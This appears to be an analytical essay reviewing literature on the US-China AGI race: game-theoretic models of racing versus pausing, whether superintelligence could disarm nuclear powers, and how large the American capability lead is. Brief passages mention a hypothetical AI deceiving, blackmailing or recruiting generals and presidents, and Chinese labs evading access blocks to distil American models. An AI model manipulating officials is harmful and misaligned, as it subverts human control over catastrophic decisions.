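Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A state that waits keeps the peace, which Tan counts as zero. The state strikes only if π × V − (1 − π) × D − I is above zero, so its threshold is:

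V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I at 1 and π at 0.9, the thresholds are:

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| AGI launch in a race | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A tenfold increase in the damage makes a nuclear strike much less attractive but has no effect on the AGI race. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prize values for which states launch even though they expect a net loss. When D is 100, the region runs from 1.1 to 12.2. If the prize is worth 5, for example, launching is worth 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5 and following is worth −10, so states launch. Both would be better off if neither launched, since each would then get zero.

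The algebra is correct, but the two cases rest on different assumptions about the rival. In the nuclear case, waiting keeps the peace. In the AGI case, the rival is certain to launch if the first state waits. Suppose instead that it launches with probability q, and that nothing changes if it doesn't. When the winner takes everything, the threshold becomes:

V* = (I + (1 − q) × (1 − π) × D) / π

This reduces to Tan's result for AGI when q is 1 and to the nuclear formula when q is 0. If the rival has a 50% chance of launching, the threshold is 6.7 when D is 100 and 56.7 when D is 1,000. If the chance is 90%, the threshold is still 12.2 when D is 1,000, 11 times the threshold in Tan's race. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain a state unless it is practically sure that its rival will launch.

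The cancellation also requires both states to be equally careful. If the leader's AGI has a 90% chance of staying under control and the leader thinks its rival's has only 85%, the leader will see waiting as riskier than launching. When D is 100, this difference is worth 5, more than the cost of building the AGI, so the leader would launch even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this difference a "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI justify their companies' work partly by the dangers of leaving AI to others. If the rival were more careful than the leader, with a 95% chance of keeping control, the threshold would rise from 1.1 to 6.7.

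Tan doubts that voluntary pauses or a serious but survivable accident would slow the race, since neither changes the payoffs. But a pause that each side could verify, or an accident that frightened both governments, would lower q. Tan similarly accepts that a leader could safely wait if monitoring showed that its rival was years from launching, although a rush might follow once both were close.

Tan's preferred remedies would be hard to carry out. One is to make whoever launches an unsafe AGI pay twice the loss it could cause each state, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize, but in the example with D at 100, the loser would need about 48% of it for states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want the winner to share some benefits, but neither proposes giving China nearly half.

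### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a more hopeful result. In the model, racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a catastrophe can do more harm than winning does good. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning, so it can make a safe outcome more likely by waiting. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

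In a simplified example, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each later has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −C, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C. Pausing is better if C is above about 2.3. Anyone who thinks human extinction is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer to pause, provided the rival pauses too.

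Roussel and colleagues find four situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may be willing to pause, but only if they trust each other. In the fourth, a leader far enough ahead pauses while the state behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier, because a state is less sure that racing would succeed.

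Those who make this case argue that fear of catastrophe is growing. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The evidence concerns researchers and the public more than decision-makers, and little of it concerns opinion in Beijing.

### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

The finding that a leader far ahead may pause gives some support to Aschenbrenner, who wants a long lead partly so that the United States has room to slow down. Supporters of racing also argue that restraint would let China win the race. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this objection to a 2025 petition for a ban on superintelligence. It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

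This is a good objection to a long American pause without a Chinese one, but a weaker objection to a pause that both sides can check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

The United States has enough computing power to do more safety research and stay ahead of China. With nine units to China's one, it could use four for safety and still have five times China's total for everything else. But this lead belongs to the country as a whole, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mainly with one another. A company that paused for six months would lose customers to another American company long before China caught up. The government would probably have to make them all slow down together, but Rendall and colleagues note that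 the Trump administration cites the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate.

The record so far gives little reason to expect leaders to slow down. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. In December 2025, the US government gave up part of its lead by offering H200 chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Anthropic showed more restraint in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos only to a short list of organisations. But this only limited who could use a finished model, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress still sped up.

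These examples mostly concern companies with leads of months, working on AI well short of superintelligence. A government with a two-year lead and clear evidence of danger might behave differently. The closest historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate once victory is clear would need a rival more willing than the Soviet Union to accept the leader's terms, or less able to catch up.

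The Cold War also offers a better precedent for safety. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose that states share solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. A leading state could do this without a treaty or a pause. Sharing would still help the rival, because a method that makes AI obey its makers would also make the rival's AI more useful to it.

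## Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to military dominance. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, so an attacker with far better drones and a hundred times the income could still lose its largest cities within an hour. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence would let a state destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could use them.

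Nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and former White House official Nikita Lalwani explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. An attacker knows where the silos are, but the missiles in them can launch within minutes. Missiles on submarines and trucks take longer to launch but are much harder to find.

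### The odds of destroying every weapon

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time, because the defender can launch whatever survives. Suppose the defender has 100 well-protected warheads and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each warhead to have a 90% chance of destroying them all.

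This calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others. In practice, 20 warheads may share a submarine, or one good decoy may fool every sensor. An average of five warheads survive in each row below, but the chance that none survive varies widely.

| How failures are linked | Chance that no warhead survives | Result if the strike falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Each warhead is a separate gamble | 0.6% | Usually a handful survive |
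| Five submarines carry 20 warheads each | 77% | At least 20 survive |
| One shared flaw decides everything | 95% | All 100 survive |

When failures are linked, a perfect strike is more likely, but a failed one is much worse. The odds are also harder to know, because an attacker can test its sensors or missiles many times and still not discover a flaw they all share.

Missile defence could partly make up for an imperfect strike. If it stopped 90% of the surviving warheads in the first row, the chance that none got through would rise to about 61%, leaving the attacker with about a 39% chance of losing at least one city.

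Experts disagree about how useful it would be to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the rest could devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader willing to lose two cities could threaten war more credibly, so a state might gain some power over its rivals even if it couldn't destroy all their weapons.

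### Fearon's case and Pimpale's reply

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He intends the argument to cover AI from current models to superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to do the greatest harm it could to the enemy's people, but a nuclear state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield.

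Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea, for example, no longer needs a powerful ally to deter an invasion.

A state could escape this situation only with a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon expects neither. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. The defender would also respond, often with measures that need no advanced AI. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first doesn't justify intensive arms racing or a preemptive attack.

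This reasoning should deter a leader who wants near-certainty, but it may not deter one who expects to lose everything anyway and would accept much worse odds.

Govind Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle to disarming a nuclear power. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading state to develop and build. The leader could then afford huge networks of satellites and interceptors, while a rival with weaker AI would still pay the old prices for countermeasures. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that preparations for a disarming strike would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

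The tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounted for 28% to 48% of spending and administration for another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% paid for making and launching the products. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, by roughly 70% to 80%. The rival's costs would probably fall too, since it could use older or open-weight models.

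Pimpale is more persuasive about surprise attacks. In peacetime, most submarines are in port and most missile trucks are in their garages, so an attacker would have only a few hidden targets to find. The defender can fix this by keeping more of both on patrol, which is expensive and wears out crews but requires no new technology.

### Finding submarines

Submarines have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface disturbances. Pimpale suggests adding satellite lasers, which can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarine the satellites find.

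Defenders can jam sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home and use the same sensors and drones to guard them. Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could move into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could follow.

Most recent research finds little danger to submarines. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that new undersea technology can protect submarines as well as threaten them. Quadir, in an article for City St George's,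 University of London, argues instead that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are making submarines easier to detect. Even if Quadir is right, a disarming strike may still be impossible, because finding some submarines is much easier than tracking all of them at once.

The Cold War is a reason for some caution. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Pimpale says that in the 1980s the Americans could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, but accepts that similar temporary advantages could arise again.

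Forecasts in decades also assume a certain speed of research. If AI compressed a century of military progress into ten years, as Aschenbrenner expects, 20 years of sensor development would take two. That speedup would cast more doubt on the timetable than on Sanchez's finding that most of the proposed methods don't improve detection at all.

### Finding mobile launchers

Crews hide missile trucks under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting, and move them between hiding places at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to find all of the trucks deep inside enemy territory within minutes or hours. AI is well suited to part of this job, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign developers many pictures for training a recognition system.

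The attacker only needs to know roughly where a truck is. On open ground, the area in which the truck could be grows with the square of its speed and of the time since it was last seen, so a truck that drives twice as fast has four times as much space to hide in. States can therefore protect launchers with better engines as well as with decoys, covered roads and more tunnels. In a crisis they could also attack the satellites, though that might itself start a war.

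In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald finds that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep these missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Sanchez's assurance for submarines covers a longer period. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) are more worried that several technologies together could expose submarines, missile trucks and bombers to constant surveillance, but they also expect new ways to deceive the searcher. A country that depends mainly on missile trucks should probably worry sooner than one with many submarines at sea.

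### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence system might have less than 30 minutes to detect hundreds of missiles, predict their paths and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at every missile, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles.

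AI could improve tracking, help tell warheads from decoys and perhaps make interceptors cheaper. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If interceptors cost $100,000, the attacker would be at a disadvantage instead, but that would require their price to fall a hundredfold. The tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would only make the two prices equal, and decoys cost much less than missiles.

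The other side could also use missiles that manoeuvre, or deliver its warheads without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle in nuclear devices beforehand, as criminals smuggle drugs.

According to Winter-Levy, most experts still think the side firing the missiles has the advantage, and the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A much larger system, such as the 100,000 space-based interceptors that Pimpale describes, would take years to build, and because the work would be visible, rivals could use that time to prepare.

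### Sabotage by small drones

*Situational Awareness* also proposes sending millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to find and sabotage nuclear forces. Ukraine has shown that something like this can work against aircraft parked in the open, by smuggling drones deep into Russia and attacking airfields there.

Nuclear missiles are harder targets. A drone the size of a mouse can't carry much fuel or explosive, and it couldn't break through a silo's heavy lid or follow a submarine across an ocean. Drones would have to reach their targets in advance, perhaps wait for weeks, and then all act within minutes. Sending more of them increases the risk of discovery. If each drone had a one-in-a-million chance of being found on a given day, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a million drones would be found that day.

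Guards could respond to the drones with shelters, nets, jamming and regular searches, and could move their trucks more often. Aschenbrenner gives no figures for the drones' range or power, so it is hard to say how much they could do. The drones look like a real danger to bombers and parked trucks but a minor one to submarines at sea.

### Cutting off the orders

An attacker could try to block the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American system for warning of attacks and sending nuclear orders has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so better targeting would make little difference.

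Hacking is more worrying, especially now that OpenAI's models have broken into a hardened test network. Winter-Levy thinks nuclear networks almost certainly have vulnerabilities and considers hacking the hardest area to assess. But an intruder would probably need access for a long time, which risks discovery, and couldn't test its attack on the real system without appearing to start a war. A simulation would be only as accurate as the intruder's knowledge of the secret network it copied.

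Disabling communications would also work only temporarily, as Fearon points out, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. States can disconnect more of their systems from other networks and keep codes on paper. Some have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were gone.

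An AI could also try to deceive, blackmail or recruit the people in charge. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could reliably control the minds of generals and presidents, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. For now, a cyberattack looks more useful for delaying retaliation during a wider strike than for preventing retaliation altogether.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

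Supporters of the dominance argument can reply that all these assessments come from human analysts, who can't know what a superintelligence might invent. Aschenbrenner suggests it might find a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Experts had failed for decades to solve several of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, so analysts' failure to imagine a way to disarm a nuclear power is weak evidence that none exists.

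Fearon calls this kind of debate "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If one side can always suppose another invention, no defence is good enough. The only sensible policy would then be to destroy all advanced AI research, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

Some limits should apply to any intelligence. A superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, recover information that no sensor collected, or predict a submarine's next turn if the captain privately rolls dice to choose it. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may also be impossible for any computer. This is less certain, because a problem can be impossible to solve exactly and still have approximate solutions that work most of the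 time. Such solutions would not be enough for a perfect strike, but they might satisfy a government that only wanted to limit the damage.

Pimpale expects an early superintelligence to start with weapons people can already foresee, and points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. But Wells is only one example of a successful prediction, and his readers could not have used the novel to design a defence.

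In its broadest form, the reply can't be tested, because showing that some ideas fail doesn't rule out others. Specific inventions are easier to test. A state could try a new sensor on its own submarines, or a deactivating device on its own warheads. But it couldn't test the device against a rival's secret designs, or find out in advance how the rival would adapt. The attacker therefore can't be sure that its new weapon will work everywhere at once, though the defender can't be sure that it is safe either.

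### How the fear alone could start a war

The belief that AI could disarm a nuclear power can be destabilizing even if it is false. Karl Mueller, whose chapter appears in the same book as Fearon's, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do.

Suppose a government believes that its rival could destroy 95 of its 100 warheads. If it waits for an attack, it expects to have five left. If it launches as soon as its radars show missiles approaching, it can use all 100, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The rival knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to strike before the government launches. Each side's fear increases the other's, even if neither wants a war. Fearon thinks this is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned disarming strike.

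Some precautions against being disarmed add to the danger. A government might let junior officers launch weapons in case it lost contact with them, or drive its missile trucks faster at the risk of more accidents. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state losing ground might let machines make launch decisions. Decoys, deeper tunnels and quieter submarines are safer because they let leaders wait. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

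Governments may also find it hard to judge the threat. Rivals can see new satellites and interceptors, but not better software for analysing intelligence that a state already collects. Winter-Levy argues that the greatest danger comes when AI improves faster than the defender can adapt, and a secret breakthrough would give the defender no warning that it needed to. A state without such software would also struggle to prove to rivals that it had none.

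Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to close what they see as gaps in their nuclear deterrents, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. They have reasons for this besides AI, but larger arsenals also make a disarming strike harder.

### What would settle the matter

Navies could learn the most by using AI to hunt their own submarines. If the AI repeatedly tracked every submarine for weeks, despite decoys and crews free to improvise, Pimpale's case would become much stronger. Sanchez's case would become much stronger if the AI found a few submarines and kept losing them. The armed forces could run similar exercises with missile trucks.

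The useful test of a missile defence would be a large salvo with decoys the defenders had never seen. Price matters as much as accuracy, because an interceptor that costs more than the warheads and decoys it has to stop can't protect a country from a large arsenal, however well it performs in a single test.

The results would probably be secret, but outsiders can watch what governments buy. The United States, Russia, China and Britain are all still building missile submarines. That is only weak evidence of confidence in the submarines, because these governments planned most of the programmes long before recent advances in AI. A sudden decision to cancel the programmes, or to spread warheads among many more hiding places, would be more informative.

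No exercise can reproduce an attack on all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once while the enemy tries to prevent it. Lalwani asks, on 80,000 Hours, whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that answer would risk the destruction of American cities, and the president would not have seen the whole plan work.

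## How large the American lead is, and whether it lasts

The arguments for dominance usually assume that the United States is ahead, so they depend largely on the size of its lead. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American company. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

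### The gap in months

The most detailed estimates for 2026 come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found similar to GPT-5.2, a model released six months before it. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

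Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April that China's best models lagged by "several months or more" (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek's own researchers estimated internally in October that they were roughly three to six months behind, according to a second-hand account in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

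Six months is a fair estimate of China's approximate lag in publicly released models in late 2026, but it may be too low, because both CAISI tests predate GPT-6 Astra and analysts tend to measure the lag when a Chinese model has just come out. If a company releases a model that is six months behind and then releases nothing for another six months, it is a year behind by then. The national lag grows less than that between releases because several Chinese companies release models at different times.

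### Why other measures show almost no gap

Some well-known measures suggest that China has nearly caught up. Stanford HAI put the performance gap at 2.7% in March 2026, even though American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its figure was about 3%, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios reported that result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

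Such figures can be accurate and still miss most of the gap, because good models have nearly mastered many of the tests. CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 vary enormously from one test to the next:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in public software | 75% | 90% |
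| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 42% | 80% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39% | 71% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21% | 57% |

The models are level on school mathematics because neither has much room to improve. On the last three tests, the best American score is roughly two to three times as high. An average over all six would mostly depend on how many tests of each kind it included.

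CAISI deals with this by estimating how hard each task is, as examiners do when students sit different papers. On its scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

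Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept PortBench private so that nobody could train on it. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

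Small differences in models' reliability lead to large differences in success on long tasks. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right, another gets 97%, and a single mistake ruins the job. The first would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second only 5% of the time. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, but results from long tests still show wide gaps. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

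Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only about three months after an American model first did so in April. China was further behind in reliability, because the best American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten. Chinese models have since improved, and GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's test.

Companies also keep some models back. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, and its preview version scored the 57% on ExploitBench. The best American model on general sale in that comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41%. Counting the Mythos preview nearly doubles the American lead over GLM-5.2, from 19 percentage points to 36. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those.

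### How China keeps up

Chan describes several ways Chinese developers make up for scarce chips. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than a model of the same size that activates all of them. Sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only part of the preceding text. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter but half a terabyte at four, so it fits on fewer chips. American companies use these methods too, but the chip shortage has forced Chinese companies to rely on them more.

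Published research and open weights spread such improvements quickly. For example, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's version of sparse attention. Earlier, Chinese developers learned from American releases. *Situational Awareness* cites a Chinese model whose design was essentially that of Meta's open Llama 2. A company that is behind has more to learn from published research than one that is ahead.

The most disputed aid is distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies said the companies spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services and used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic blocks. They said the companies also tried to obtain the models' step-by-step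 reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than the answer alone. The same month, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. Chan wants to stop it too, but thinks it can improve a model only so far, and points to original Chinese research that American researchers respect. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated internally that losing distillation entirely could increase their lag to nine months. If so, distillation shortens their lag by about three to six months. That is a large benefit, but a company that could stay within nine months of the frontier without it has considerable ability of its own.

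In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. The distinction matters for anyone who wants the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would soon have nothing new to distil. They would then have to rely largely on their own research and chips to catch up, and today's lag is a poor guide to how long that would take.

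Stealing a model's weights would help far more than distillation, because the thief would get the whole model at once. *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that China could easily steal American algorithms, and perhaps the weights, unless laboratories improved their security. The agencies' September complaint is about companies that queried American models. Querying is slower and easier to interrupt than running a stolen copy.

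### The delays of November 2026

Copying American models and renting American chips both became harder in autumn 2026. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new American rule on remote access could delay the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

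Moonshot depends more on foreign computing power. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot expects that losing this access completely would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy, and that it is trying to rent more computing capacity in Europe.

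Nearly all of this comes from anonymous insiders, and a company that is behind schedule has a reason to blame Washington. Still, the accounts are consistent with what DeepSeek has said about its shortage of compute. They suggest that China got close to the frontier partly by relying on American models and chips, which it may now lose access to.

### What could widen the lead

More compute lets American companies run more experiments. They can also use better AI to do the research, which would widen their lead further if it speeds up progress and rivals can't get equally good AI.

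The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used Anthropic's internal data to compare recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. It found that speed had doubled, mostly because of AI assistance, but only on well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate than deciding what to work on. Anthropic said it redacted some of the evidence because it could help other developers accelerate. The company then announced that it had met its own safety threshold for accelerated progress. It said that current models had not shown such progress, and based the announcement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

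A second sign comes from OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Normally each further reduction takes much more compute than the last, so progress should have slowed. The record doesn't show that AI assistance caused the change, since more chips, better data or human ideas could also lower the loss. A fall in loss also doesn't reliably predict how much better a model's work will be.

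Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company credited its unusually good Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the help became important very recently or Kavukcuoglu was speaking loosely.

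AI assistance has probably sped up research modestly at one or two American companies. Chinese researchers can get some of the same help from open models and from American models they reach through resellers. American companies have an exclusive advantage only to the extent that they keep their best models for themselves.

### How many months a compute advantage buys

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, by Parrack's estimate, and the United States as a whole has about nine times China's. A short calculation shows why this gives a lead of months instead of years. The compute in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms are worth another 2.8-fold, because they halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together these make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year. If a follower has the same algorithms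 and its compute grows at the same rate, its lag stays constant:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A ratio of 3.5 gives a lag of about six months, and a ratio of nine gives about 11. Doubling the ratio adds just over three months to the lag.

The six-month result is close to the measured lag partly by luck. Chinese companies don't know everything American ones do, which should put them further behind, but distillation gives them results without the compute that first produced them. The formula also leaves out experiments. Parrack estimates that an American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. At that rate, a Chinese lab working entirely alone would fall nearly six months further behind every year. But CAISI's 2026 estimates of six and eight months are close to the average lag of seven months since 2023,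 so Chinese labs must be making up most of the difference, presumably through copying and better engineering. If copying became harder, the same compute gap could therefore lead to a larger capability gap.

### What became of two forecasts

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued in 2024 that China could still compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought China's existing 7-nanometre manufacturing was good enough for AI chips, and saw a reasonable chance that China would make them in large numbers within a few years. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States does.

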